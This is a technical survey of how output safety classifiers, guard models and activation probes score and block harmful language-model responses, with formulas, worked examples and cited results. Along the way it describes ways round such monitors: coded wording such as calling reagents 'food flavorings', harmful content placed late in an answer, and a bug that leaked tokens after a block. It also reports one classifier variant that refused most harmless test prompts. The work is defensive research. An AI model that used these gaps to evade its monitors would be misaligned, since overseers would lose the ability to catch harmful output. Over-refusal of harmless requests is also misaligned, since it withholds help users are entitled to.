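# Comparing how well output safety classifiers block high-risk language model responses

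## What an output safety classifier does, and what counts as a high-risk response

An output safety classifier scores a language model's response for harm before it reaches the user, and blocks the response if the score passes a threshold. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get answers the model would normally refuse. If a jailbreak gets the model to answer, the classifier can still block the response.

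A classifier's block differs from a model's own refusal, though a user may not notice. A model refuses by writing ordinary text, whereas a classifier's verdict makes other software cut off or discard text that the model has already produced. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, lists the two separately, with a different signal for each. Comparisons of classifiers also have to exclude the model's own refusals from the count of responses the classifier blocked.

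### From tokens to a verdict

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a user asking how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. Suppose a model begins to answer with a list of steps. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations, which it uses to pick the next token. The classifier turns the text or the hidden states into a single score. The operator has already chosen a threshold, often by checking how many harmless examples it would block. If the score is below the threshold, the user sees the answer. Otherwise, the system treats the answer as high-risk and the operator's software intervenes.

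Systems differ in what they show the user after a classifier fires. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), describes the simplest arrangement, in which a stock apology replaces the response. Anthropic's API can stop a response midway and return the stop reason "refusal" with a category such as "cyber". In Microsoft's Azure service, the request either fails with an error or ends with a notice that the content filter acted. When a classifier fires on a biology question put to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so the user still gets an answer.

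The software around a classifier can fail even when the classifier scores a response correctly. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paid outsiders to attack a guarded model. One reported attack initially appeared to succeed completely, but the cause was an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

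### Prompt, response or exchange

A prompt classifier assesses the prompt before the model writes a response, so it is not an output safety classifier. The two need to be distinguished carefully because much of the published evidence is about prompts.

Mishra and colleagues measured how often the label on a prompt matches the label on the response. They had seven open-weight models answer about 6,000 prompts, which gave 41,944 prompt-response pairs. The prompts already had labels from their source datasets. A language model then judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent, and two people checked a sample. The prompt and response labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs, barely better than chance. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful. Whether a response was harmful also depended on the model. Of the 509 prompts that led to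 a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 did so for all seven.

The agreement figure probably exaggerates the gap. About 84% of the malicious prompts come from two datasets in which "malicious" means prompt injection, an attempt to override a system's instructions, and an injection may not ask for anything dangerous. The authors acknowledge this mismatch. Even so, a model can respond safely to a harmful request, and a label on the prompt doesn't show whether it did. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026), which covers models that accept images as well as text, divides replies to harmful requests into refusals, lectures about the law, and compliance. A prompt classifier that detects the request blocks all three, though only compliance does harm.

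Judging the response alone has the opposite weakness, because it misses responses that are unsafe only in context. "Yes, that's fine, go ahead" is harmless after "May I have the last biscuit?" but dangerous after "I've drunk a bottle of wine, may I drive home?" *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset built around this problem. Annotators first judged each response without its context, then judged those that passed as safe again with the context restored. "I think so" passes the first round but fails the second if it answers a racist generalisation.

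Attackers can exploit the same gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers told a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". The response then looks innocent to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt that set up the code. To address this, the paper proposes an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with its prompt.

Including the prompt could make a safe answer to a harmful question seem riskier than it is. To prevent this, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) specify in *FlexGuard*'s instructions for grading responses that the user's question is only context and never counts as risky content.

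### When the check runs, and where

A classifier can score a response after it is finished or as it streams. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, released a version of its classifier for each approach. Checking the finished response uses the full text, but the operator must either withhold the text until the check is done or let the user read it unchecked. A streaming check can stop a response early, but it is based on only part of the text. Sharma and colleagues compute a score at every token, while Cunningham and colleagues check tokens in batches.

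Streaming also requires choosing how many flags should stop a response. *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a response as unsafe if a streaming classifier triggers at any point. Under that rule, a single false alarm can end a long, harmless answer, and longer answers have more chances for one. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a rule that lets the model continue until the classifier has flagged *k* tokens. A larger *k* reduces the chance that false alarms will stop a harmless answer, but it lets more harmful text through before the stop.

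Two streaming scores may measure different things. The classifier of Sharma and colleagues estimates, from the text so far, whether the full response will be harmful. The Qwen Team trained the streaming version of its classifier to mark the point at which the text is already harmful. To find that point in the training examples, the team had other models continue each partial response many times. A token counted as that point if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a judge model also classified the partial text itself as unsafe. An opening such as "Sure! Here is how to get into your neighbour's Wi-Fi" could reasonably get a high score from the first classifier without being flagged by the second.

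Forecasting from the beginning of a response seems to work well in ordinary cases. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on full responses, then showed them only the beginnings. Given the first 30% of the tokens, the classifiers reached roughly 85–95% of their full-response result on the study's main accuracy measure. This is unsurprising because a model's first words often reveal whether it is refusing or complying. The test does not cover the harder case of an attacker who asks the model to open harmlessly and put the dangerous part at the end.

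The other design choice is where the score comes from. A guard model is a separate language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It needs only the text, so it can check the output of any model, but it requires running a second model. A safety head is a small classifier attached to the hidden states of the model that is writing the response. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the hidden-state values and applies a threshold. *AERIC* (2026) calls monitoring "same-pass" when it uses only what the writing model has already computed. A safety head therefore adds very little computation, but it can be used only by people with access to the hidden states, which rules out most customers of a commercial model.

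The term "classification head" can mislead. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard has one, and the output classifier of Sharma and colleagues has a similar part, but both are guard models because the head takes its input from the hidden states of a separate model. Real systems also mix the designs. Cunningham and colleagues screen all traffic with a linear probe and pass suspicious exchanges to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. OpenAI describes a similar mixture for two of its GPT-5.6 models, with activation classifiers that can interrupt an answer and a separate scan of certain conversations.

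### What "high-risk" can mean

Which responses should be blocked is a separate question from how a classifier works. Researchers use at least three definitions of a high-risk response, and these definitions do not cover the same responses.

Under the broadest definition, a high-risk response is any response that breaches a written content policy, however mildly. The Qwen Team's policy covers violence and "guidance or advice for non-violent illegal activities", but also insults, copyright violations and false political claims. The team adds a middle label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. The classifier treats such content as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

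A severity grade measures how harmful the content is. Microsoft sorts text into safe, low, medium and high, and sets the default threshold at medium for both prompts and responses. Ding and colleagues use five tiers, from benign to extreme, on a scale from 0 to 100. An operator can set the threshold at 20 for a strict service, 40 for a moderate one or 60 for a loose one.

The narrowest definition asks how much real help the response gives to someone who means harm. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, set out OpenAI's version, which the company wrote for training its models and not for a classifier. The test is "meaningful facilitation": whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Sharma and colleagues turn a similar idea into a count. For each dangerous question, a language model draws up a rubric of the technical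 points that a useful answer would contain, and a grader awards marks for the points it finds. Cunningham and colleagues call a response harmful if it earns at least half the marks of the same question answered by a model without safeguards. The bar is therefore relative, and a weak model sets a low one. (Their term "high-risk vulnerability" describes an attack and not a response: one that clears this bar on more than five of eight test questions.)

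In a borderline case, a user asks how car thieves work, and the model replies with a broad overview of commonly known methods, without tools or steps. Yuan and colleagues list an almost identical response as permissible, but under a literal reading of the Qwen policy it is guidance on stealing. On Ding and colleagues' scale, it fits best in the 41–60 band, which for illegal behaviour covers ideas without specific steps, tools or code, so whether it is classed as unsafe depends on the operator's threshold. In the table, it appears between a milder and a more serious answer to the same question. These placements come from applying the published definitions by hand, not from running a classifier.

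| Response about car theft | Any policy breach | Severity, strict (20) | Severity, moderate (40) | Severity, loose (60) | Real help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks that thefts are rising, no methods | Show | Block | Show | Show | Show |
| Broad overview of known methods | Block | Block | Block | Show | Show |
| Specific steps and tools | Block | Block | Block | Block | Block |

The definitions differ in what they measure as well as where they set the threshold. An insult breaches the Qwen policy, while Microsoft grades "I hate you! You are so stupid" as low, which is below its default threshold. Microsoft grades praise for a massacre as high, but the same text would score zero on a rubric of technical steps. Instructions for stealing a car give real help, but they fall outside Microsoft's four graded categories for text, which are hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm.

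The number of responses counted as harmful depends heavily on the definition. Ding and colleagues assembled 2,000 graded responses, half of them benign and the rest divided equally among the four higher tiers. About 1,000 of these responses are therefore unsafe under the strict setting, 750 under the moderate setting and 500 under the loose setting. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) requires annotators to label each text separately under three criteria, without inferring one label from another. Under one criterion, a text that asks for harmful instructions is safe unless it also provides them, and under another, a text that quotes harmful content is safe unless the author endorses it.

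People can still disagree about which responses are harmful when they use the same definition. Two people checked the same 1,050 pairs for Mishra and colleagues, answering the same question about each. One marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103.

### Four outcomes

Once somebody has settled which responses are harmful, every verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Blocked | Shown |
|---|---|---|
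| **Harmful response** | Correct block (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| **Harmless response** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass (true negative) |

Lowering the threshold moves responses from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, so the classifier blocks more harmful responses but also more good ones. A response stopped midway counts as "blocked", even though the user has already read the start of it, which may be enough to cause harm if the answer is dangerous.

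A response's row depends on the definition of high-risk, while its column depends only on the classifier and its threshold. Blocking the overview of car thieves' methods counts as a correct block under the Qwen policy but a false alarm under OpenAI's. Two studies using different definitions could therefore report different error rates for the same classifier on the same responses, even if neither made a mistake.

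## How binary classifiers score a response

A binary classifier sorts responses into two classes, harmful and harmless. Most score a response from 0 to 1 by estimating the probability that it is harmful. Guard models and safety heads, including linear probes, compute this score in different ways, but they learn from labelled examples, usually with the same loss function.

### Training with cross-entropy

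Write *y* = 1 for a response labelled harmful, *y* = 0 for one labelled harmless, and *p* for the classifier's estimate of the probability of harm. The cross-entropy loss on that example is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where log is the natural logarithm. One of the two terms is always zero, so a harmful response contributes −log *p* and a harmless one −log(1 − *p*). If a response is harmful and the classifier gives it 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If the classifier gives it 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Training adjusts the classifier's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss, so confident mistakes have the most influence. The definition of a high-risk response enters the classifier here, through *y*.

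Some developers reverse the labels. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, so its system acts when the score falls below the threshold.

A guard model that outputs its verdict as text selects from its whole vocabulary rather than from two classes, so the loss is the negative log of the probability it assigned to the correct word.

### A guard model's first word

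Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) is an early example of this design. The operator's software builds one long prompt from the safety policy, the conversation and an instruction to classify the response. The guard model reads it and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

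probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. The model is trained to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability of "unsafe" at that position can serve as the score.

Software that reads only the word "safe" or "unsafe" discards its probability and leaves the operator with a fixed threshold. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses that probability to calculate a score. The score is *p* if the first token is "unsafe" with probability *p*, and 1 − *p* if it is "safe" with probability *p*. The study classifies prompts, but the calculation is the same for responses.

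Suppose a guard model gives "safe" a probability of 0.70, "unsafe" 0.27 and all other tokens a total of 0.03. The rule in *TWGuard* gives a score of 0.30, because it counts the other tokens as unsafe too. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a model that answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a risk is present. Its method adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of each word among the most likely tokens, then divides the "Yes" total by the combined total for both words. In the example, that would give 0.27 / 0.97, or 0.28. The difference matters only for responses near the threshold.

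These scores may not be accurate probabilities of harm, even though they look like probabilities. If they were accurate, about 80% of the responses scored 0.8 would be harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that, on test sets that include user prompts, the probabilities from two strong guard models, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, fitted the labels less well than those from the paper's own model.

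*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tests response scoring more directly, by replacing every response with a single space and running Llama Guard on the result. The average probability of "safe" was 62.1% after safe prompts and 29.0% after unsafe ones. A blank response can't help anyone do harm, so the score must partly reflect the prompt. An operator is therefore better off testing thresholds on real responses than assuming that 0.5 means an even chance of harm.

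### Guard models that reason first

Some guard models write out their reasoning before the verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents ARBITER, which writes a hypothesis that the text is safe, another that it is unsafe, and a deliberation that compares them, and then gives its verdict. Because the verdict is no longer the first token, a score based on it depends on the particular reasoning the model wrote.

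Writing the extra text makes ARBITER slower. On 500 prompts, it took 0.664 seconds per example, compared with 0.067 seconds for a version without reasoning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) keeps the same stages but replaces the written text with 32 special tokens whose representations the model learns in training. Eight tokens represent the safe hypothesis, eight the unsafe one and sixteen the deliberation. The software appends them to the input, so the guard model can process them without writing anything.

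A guard's written reasoning may not determine its verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes a linear probe trained on a reasoning guard's hidden state at the moment of the verdict, then applied to hidden states from earlier in the reasoning. The paper concludes that the verdict was fixed before the guard wrote its reasoning. Regenerating the reasoning also almost never changed the verdict. These results cover only the guards tested, and reasoning might matter more on harder examples.

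A system can also run the slow guard only on doubtful cases. *PGuard* (2026) describes a safety head that scores every token, with separate thresholds for prompts and responses, and passes only flagged content to a reasoning guard.

### Encoders that write nothing

In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) argue that generating text is a wasteful way to choose between labels. Their classifier is an encoder, a type of language model that reads a whole text at once and produces a hidden state for each token without generating text. It has 0.3 billion parameters, while the guard models they compare it with have 7 to 27 billion.

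The input lists the tasks and their possible labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", followed by the text to classify. A marker token precedes each label. Since every token's hidden state draws on the entire input, the state at a label's marker combines information about the label and the text. A small two-layer network turns that state into a logit, and a softmax over the "safe" and "unsafe" logits gives the two probabilities. The same forward pass can also detect refusals and score 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies.

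Processing text in both directions helps when the important words come late in a response, but it is poorly suited to streaming because each new token changes the hidden states of all the earlier ones. The encoder therefore has to reprocess the text to update its score.

### Two safety heads

A safety head doesn't need to process the response again because it uses the hidden states that the language model computed while generating it. In *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025), the head is a small neural network that takes the last-layer hidden state at each token and outputs probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe".

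ShieldHead needs a label for each token, but its training data had only one label for each prompt and one for each response, which the paper calls sentence-level labels. It starts by copying each response's label to all its tokens, which marks even "the" as unsafe in an unsafe response, and then corrects these labels during training.

To do this, the training program keeps a prototype for each class, which is a running average of the hidden states that the head assigns to that class most confidently. It measures how close a token's hidden state is to each prototype and converts the results into probabilities with a softmax. It then updates the token's label:

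new label = m × old label + (1 − m) × prototype estimate

The value of *m* falls from 0.98 to 0.5 during training, as the prototypes become more reliable. Suppose the word "the" starts with an unsafe label of 1 and the prototypes put its probability of being unsafe at 0.2. An early update changes the label to 0.984, and a late one changes it to 0.6.

The full loss adds three cross-entropy terms:

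loss = prompt loss + response loss + λ × token loss

The prompt and response losses use the head's output at the last token of each text, where the hidden state can include information from every earlier token. The token loss uses the corrected labels, and λ sets its weight.

Correcting the token labels seems to help slightly. Xuan and colleagues report the average F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, on two sets of labelled responses. The full method scored 81.7. It scored 80.0 without the token loss and 79.7 with uncorrected token labels, so uncorrected labels were no better than none.

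The evidence that ShieldHead identifies the unsafe tokens correctly is weaker. Two people labelled 2,694 tokens from 30 prompt-response pairs, marking every token after the first unsafe one as unsafe too. ShieldHead reached an F1 of 84.7 on these tokens, but flagging every token would have scored about 78.6, because 1,745 of them were unsafe.

The head also had very few training examples of a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. Of the 37,976 prompt-response pairs in the training data, 8,383 have an unsafe response, and only 27 of those have a safe prompt.

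Because token labels are missing, Xu and colleagues score whole segments instead. Their system speeds up writing by using a small model to draft the next segment and a large model to check it. The safety head takes the large model's final-layer hidden state at the segment's last token. The head's first layer reduces the *d* numbers in that state to *d*/2, and its second layer reduces those to one. A sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), then converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. For the Qwen3-32B model, *d* is 5,120 and the head has about 13 million parameters.

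For training, the researchers split each response at its line breaks and built a series of prefixes, each one segment longer than the last. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model labelled every prefix. The head therefore learns from the kind of partial text it will score in use, but it also learns Qwen3Guard's mistakes.

When the head flags a segment, SafeSpec normally goes back, adds a safety reminder and tries other continuations. The researchers tested a version that refused as soon as the head flagged anything. With Qwen3-32B, this version refused 73% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive refusal, compared with 10% for the normal version. They attribute this to the head's high false-positive rate.

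### A linear probe, and the problem of streaming

A linear probe has no intermediate layer. It applies a sigmoid directly to a weighted sum of the hidden state:

z = w · h + b, and p = σ(z)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a learned constant and *z* is the logit. A positive logit means a probability above 0.5. A probe can use the hidden state from one layer or the states from all layers joined into one list.

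*Undercurrent* (2026) demonstrates the whole process on GPT-2, a small, old language model. A probe on layer 6 gave "Thanks for sharing, the recipe looks great" a score of 0.025, and the model continued generating text. The probe gave an insult a score of 0.991, above the threshold of 0.5, and the software stopped the model after one token. Both texts were prompts, and the demonstration is more about the software than the quality of the probe.

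*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) points out that training data usually has one label for the whole exchange, while a streaming classifier must produce a verdict at each token. Scoring a response takes more care because of this mismatch.

Two answers can open with the same harmless paragraph about storing bleach, after which one gives safety advice and the other explains how to make a toxic gas. The answers are labeled 0 and 1, but the probe receives identical hidden states throughout the opening. If training applies the ordinary binary cross-entropy loss at every token, the total for each shared token is −log *p* − log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.5. That score would be a fair estimate of the chance that the answer turns harmful, but a poor reason to interrupt it during the harmless opening.

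### Averaging the logits and weighting the loss

Cunningham and colleagues change the training in two ways. They first average the logits over a sliding window of the last *M* tokens:

aₜ = (1/M) × (sum of the logits from token t − M + 1 to token t)

The probability of harm at token *t* is then σ(aₜ). They use a window of 16 tokens, but a window of three is enough to show the effect on a five-token response. The table compares a harmless response that has one stray high logit with a response that becomes harmful at the third token. The numbers are invented, and the threshold is a probability of 0.5.

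| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless:** raw logit | −4 | −3 | 3 | −4 | −2 |
| Averaged logit | – | – | −1.33 | −1.33 | −1 |
| Probability after averaging | – | – | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| **Harmful:** raw logit | −4 | −3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Averaged logit | – | – | −1.33 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Probability after averaging | – | – | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

Without averaging, the third token of the harmless response has a probability of 0.95 and triggers a block. With averaging, the probability never rises above 0.27, so the user sees the full response. Averaging also delays the block on the harmful response from the third token to the fourth. It doesn't remove every spike, and a logit above 7 at the third token of the harmless response would still have triggered a block.

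Averaging doesn't solve the bleach problem, so the second change gives each position in the exchange its own weight in the loss:

wₜ = exp(aₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(aₛ/τ)

loss = Σₜ wₜ × CE(y, σ(aₜ))

CE is the cross-entropy loss from before, *y* is the label of the whole exchange, and both sums run over every position with a full window. The temperature τ is a constant that controls how unequal the weights are. A value near zero puts almost all the weight on the highest-scoring position, and a very large value weights all positions equally. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

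In the harmful response above, the weights for tokens 3, 4 and 5 are about 0.004, 0.065 and 0.931. The probe gave token 3 a low score, which looks like an error because the whole exchange is labeled "harmful". With equal weights, the loss would be 0.61, and most of it would come from that token. With the new weights, the loss is only 0.04. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless without much penalty, as long as it gives a high score later.

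The same weights also increase the loss from false alarms. If the exchange with those scores had been harmless, the loss would have been 1.94 with equal weights and 3.84 with the new ones. This suits streaming, where one confident false alarm ends the response. The weights always add up to one, so a probe that gives every position in a harmful exchange a low score is still penalized.

When running the probe, Cunningham and colleagues replace the sliding window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit into a single running value, so the software stores one number between tokens instead of the last 16. They did not try this average during training. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the probe let fewer attacks through with both changes than with either alone.

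### Other ways to handle missing token labels

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses one label per chunk of text, which is finer-grained than one label for the whole exchange but requires fewer labels than marking every token. Its probe also includes a small recurrent network that carries information from one token to the next. This lets the probe learn how to combine evidence over time instead of always taking a plain average, as a sliding window does.

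*NExT-Guard* needs no token labels at all. It takes the hidden states of an existing guard model and passes them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. For each labelled exchange, the method records the highest value that each feature reaches. It then scores the feature:

feature score = (mean on unsafe exchanges − mean on safe exchanges) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

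The method keeps the highest-scoring features, typically 32. To get the risk at a token, it multiplies each feature's value there by that feature's score and adds the results. A linear probe also uses a weighted sum, but here the weights come from a simple statistic instead of from minimising a loss. The paper argues that training on token labels encourages classifiers to react to isolated keywords. Its evidence includes a test on 300 responses in which people marked the first unsafe token, where two classifiers trained on token labels tended to flag the response before that point. Flagging a response early isn't necessarily a mistake if the classifier is meant to forecast how the response will end.

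### What a verdict costs

An all-layer linear probe multiplies each hidden-state number by a weight and adds up the results. With *L* layers and *d* numbers per layer, this takes about 2 × *L* × *d* operations per token. A separate language model with *N* parameters needs about 2 × *N* operations per token, since each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with Google's Gemma 3 models, but they use the wrong dimensions for the 27-billion-parameter version. It has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which gives about 667,000 operations per token. They list 46 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives 377,000. The 46 layers may come from the older Gemma 2 27B, which has that many according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026).

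Their figure for a separate classifier is more accurate. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3.88 billion parameters for the language part of the 4B model, which gives 7.8 billion operations per token, close to their estimate of 8 billion. The separate model therefore needs about 12,000 times as much computation as the probe. With the wrong dimensions the ratio would be about 21,000, so the error does not affect their conclusion that the probe's computation is negligible.

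| Component | Calculation | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| All-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B | 2 × 62 × 5,376 | 667,000 per token |
| SafeSpec's head on Qwen3-32B | 2 × 13.1 million | 26 million per segment |
| GLiGuard | 2 × 0.3 billion | 0.6 billion per token, per reading |
| Gemma 3 4B as a guard model | 2 × 3.88 billion | 7.8 billion per token |
| Gemma 3 27B writing the response | 2 × 27.0 billion | 54 billion per token |

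By this estimate, a 4B guard model adds about 14% to the compute needed for each token that Gemma 3 27B generates, while the probe adds about 0.001%. The guard model also has to process the policy and the prompt. The formula leaves out the compute for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. That compute grows with the length of the text.

Operation counts also miss the main drawback of a reasoning guard, which is delay. A graphics processor can read many tokens in parallel, but a guard model must write them one after another, so writing 238 tokens takes longer than reading 238 tokens even though the formula assigns it no more operations. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a reasoning guard wrote about 238 tokens per verdict and typically took about 10 seconds. ResponseGuard, the paper's own model, outputs only a label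 and took 68 milliseconds. Xuan and colleagues measured an even shorter time for their safety head, which added 0.4 milliseconds per token to the 48 milliseconds that an 8-billion-parameter model needed to write the token.

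## How contrastive and geometric classifiers score a response

A linear probe and a guard model both learn their scoring formula by minimising a loss. A geometric classifier scores a response by the distance, angle or position of its vector relative to reference examples or regions. Contrastive training is often used alongside geometric scoring, but at an earlier stage. It adjusts the network that produces the vectors so that texts of the same class end up close together and texts of different classes end up far apart, but it doesn't itself produce a verdict.

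In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) separate contrastive training from scoring. They train one encoder contrastively, then score its vectors both with a logistic classifier, which has the same form as a linear probe, and by comparing distances. Other methods use either contrastive training or geometric scoring, but not both. Li and Zhan's OutGuard classifier has a contrastive term in its training but outputs a binary score, while Latent Guard applies a geometric rule to a model's ordinary hidden states without contrastive training.

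Most research on these rules uses them to score prompts. The formulas work equally well on a vector taken from a response, but the reference examples then have to be responses too.

### A contrastive loss in full

Qiu and Li start with a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole text into one vector. In one of their four datasets, each text is a user's question joined to a model's answer, with a single safety label for the pair. The other three contain only what users wrote.

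Training works on pairs of texts. A same-class pair contains two harmful texts or two harmless ones, and a mixed pair contains one of each. The encoder's vectors give each pair a cosine similarity *s*, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The loss, called CoSENT, is

L = log(1 + Σₚ Σₙ exp[λ(sₙ − sₚ)])

The sums run over every combination of a same-class pair *p* and a mixed pair *n* in the batch, and the constant λ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is close to zero when every same-class pair is clearly more similar than every mixed pair.

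Suppose a batch has two same-class pairs, one harmful with similarity 0.6 and one harmless with similarity 0.9, and a mixed pair with similarity 0.7. With λ = 10, the harmful pair contributes exp(1) = 2.72 and the harmless pair exp(−2) = 0.14, so the loss is log(1 + 2.72 + 0.14) = 1.35. Almost all of the loss comes from the harmful pair because its similarity is lower than the mixed pair's. If training lowers the mixed pair's similarity to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.007.

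Swapping the labels "harmful" and "harmless" throughout the data would leave this loss unchanged, because the formula treats a pair of harmful examples the same way as a pair of harmless ones. The trained encoder can therefore separate the two classes without indicating which is harmful, and the scoring rule adds that information.

The loss also groups all harmful texts together, so it pulls the embeddings of bomb-making instructions towards those of racist insults. Qiu and Li tried another round of training on subgroups within the harmful class, and their geometric rule allows several reference points per class.

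### When only some tokens are harmful

Li and Zhan apply the contrast within a single response. OutGuard is a safety head that uses the hidden states of all the tokens in a response. For its training data, a language model judges the text of each response and assigns it one label. Refusals and lectures count as harmless even when the request was harmful.

As with the bleach answers in the previous section, a label of "harmful" doesn't mean that every token is harmful. Li and Zhan treat this as multiple-instance learning, in which the response is a "bag" of tokens and only the bag has a label. At each layer, the head computes an attention score *uᵢ* for each token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the hidden states:

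uᵢ = w · [tanh(V hᵢ) ⊙ σ(U hᵢ)]

aᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

z = Σᵢ aᵢ hᵢ

Here *V*, *U* and *w* are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The tanh function maps each number into the range from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid σ scales it by a factor between 0 and 1. A linear layer and another sigmoid turn the vector *z*, which represents the whole response, into a probability of harm. Training uses the usual cross-entropy loss.

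In a four-token response with attention scores of 0, 0, 0 and 3, the last token gets a weight of 0.87 and the others get 0.04 each. A plain average would give each token 0.25, so a short harmful phrase would have much less influence on the score. OutGuard uses these softmax weights to compute the score itself, while Cunningham and colleagues use similar weights only in the training loss.

The full loss has three parts:

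loss = cross-entropy + λₑ × entropy + λ꜀ × contrastive loss

The entropy, −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ, is 1.39 when four tokens have equal weights and 0.53 in the example above, so this term favours concentrating the weight on a few tokens. For the contrastive term, the training program selects the tokens with the largest weights as key tokens:

contrastive loss = −(1/|P|) Σ log [exp(sim(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ)/τ)]

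The outer sum runs over the set *P* of key tokens. For each one, hᵢ⁺ is another key token paired with it, and the inner sum runs over the tokens not selected. The function sim is cosine similarity and τ is a temperature. The loss falls when key tokens are similar to each other and different from the unselected tokens.

The printed formula seems to omit a step. The writing model's hidden states are fixed, so training could not change the similarities between them. Li and Zhan mention a "contrastive embedding space", which suggests that the head first passes the hidden states through a learned layer.

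This contrast also differs from the one in CoSENT because it applies within every response, including harmless ones, and never compares one response with another. Only the cross-entropy term uses the label. OutGuard trains one such head per layer, keeps the heads that score above 0.9 on a validation measure, and takes their majority vote.

### Directions and angles

Some geometric rules need hardly any training. A developer can run labelled examples through a model, collect the hidden states at one layer, and average them within each class. Call the harmful mean μ_H and the safe mean μ_S. The mean-difference direction and the score of a new hidden state *h* are

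w = (μ_H − μ_S) / ‖μ_H − μ_S‖, and score = w · h

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted this direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Each prompt has many tokens, so the method takes the highest value that each coordinate of the hidden state reaches at any token. The score is a weighted sum, exactly as in a linear probe, but the weights come from subtracting one average from another.

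A difference of means picks up anything that distinguishes the two sets of examples, whether or not it relates to harm. In Llorente-Saguer's data, the harmful prompts all ended with a full stop and the harmless ones usually didn't. Punctuation alone would have separated them almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation before fitting anything. Sets of harmful and harmless responses could also differ in length or the use of numbered steps.

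The direction also depends on how the developer extracts the vector. On four models, Llorente-Saguer extracted one direction from the highest value across tokens and another from the hidden state at the last token before the reply. At the same layer, the two directions were about 73° apart, yet both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. This makes it hard to argue that the method finds a single "harm direction" inside the model.

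Latent Guard, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, introduced, uses angles instead of a projection. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, give its score as

score = (1/(L + 1)) × Σ [cos(h, μ_H) − cos(h, μ_S)]

The sum runs over the model's *L* layers plus the initial embedding, with separate means and hidden states at each. Latent Guard flags the prompt if the score is zero or higher. Cosines don't depend on the length of a vector, so layers with large hidden states don't dominate the average. If the cosine at one layer is 0.8 with the harmful mean and 0.6 with the safe mean, that layer adds 0.2 to the sum, even though the vector is fairly close to both means.

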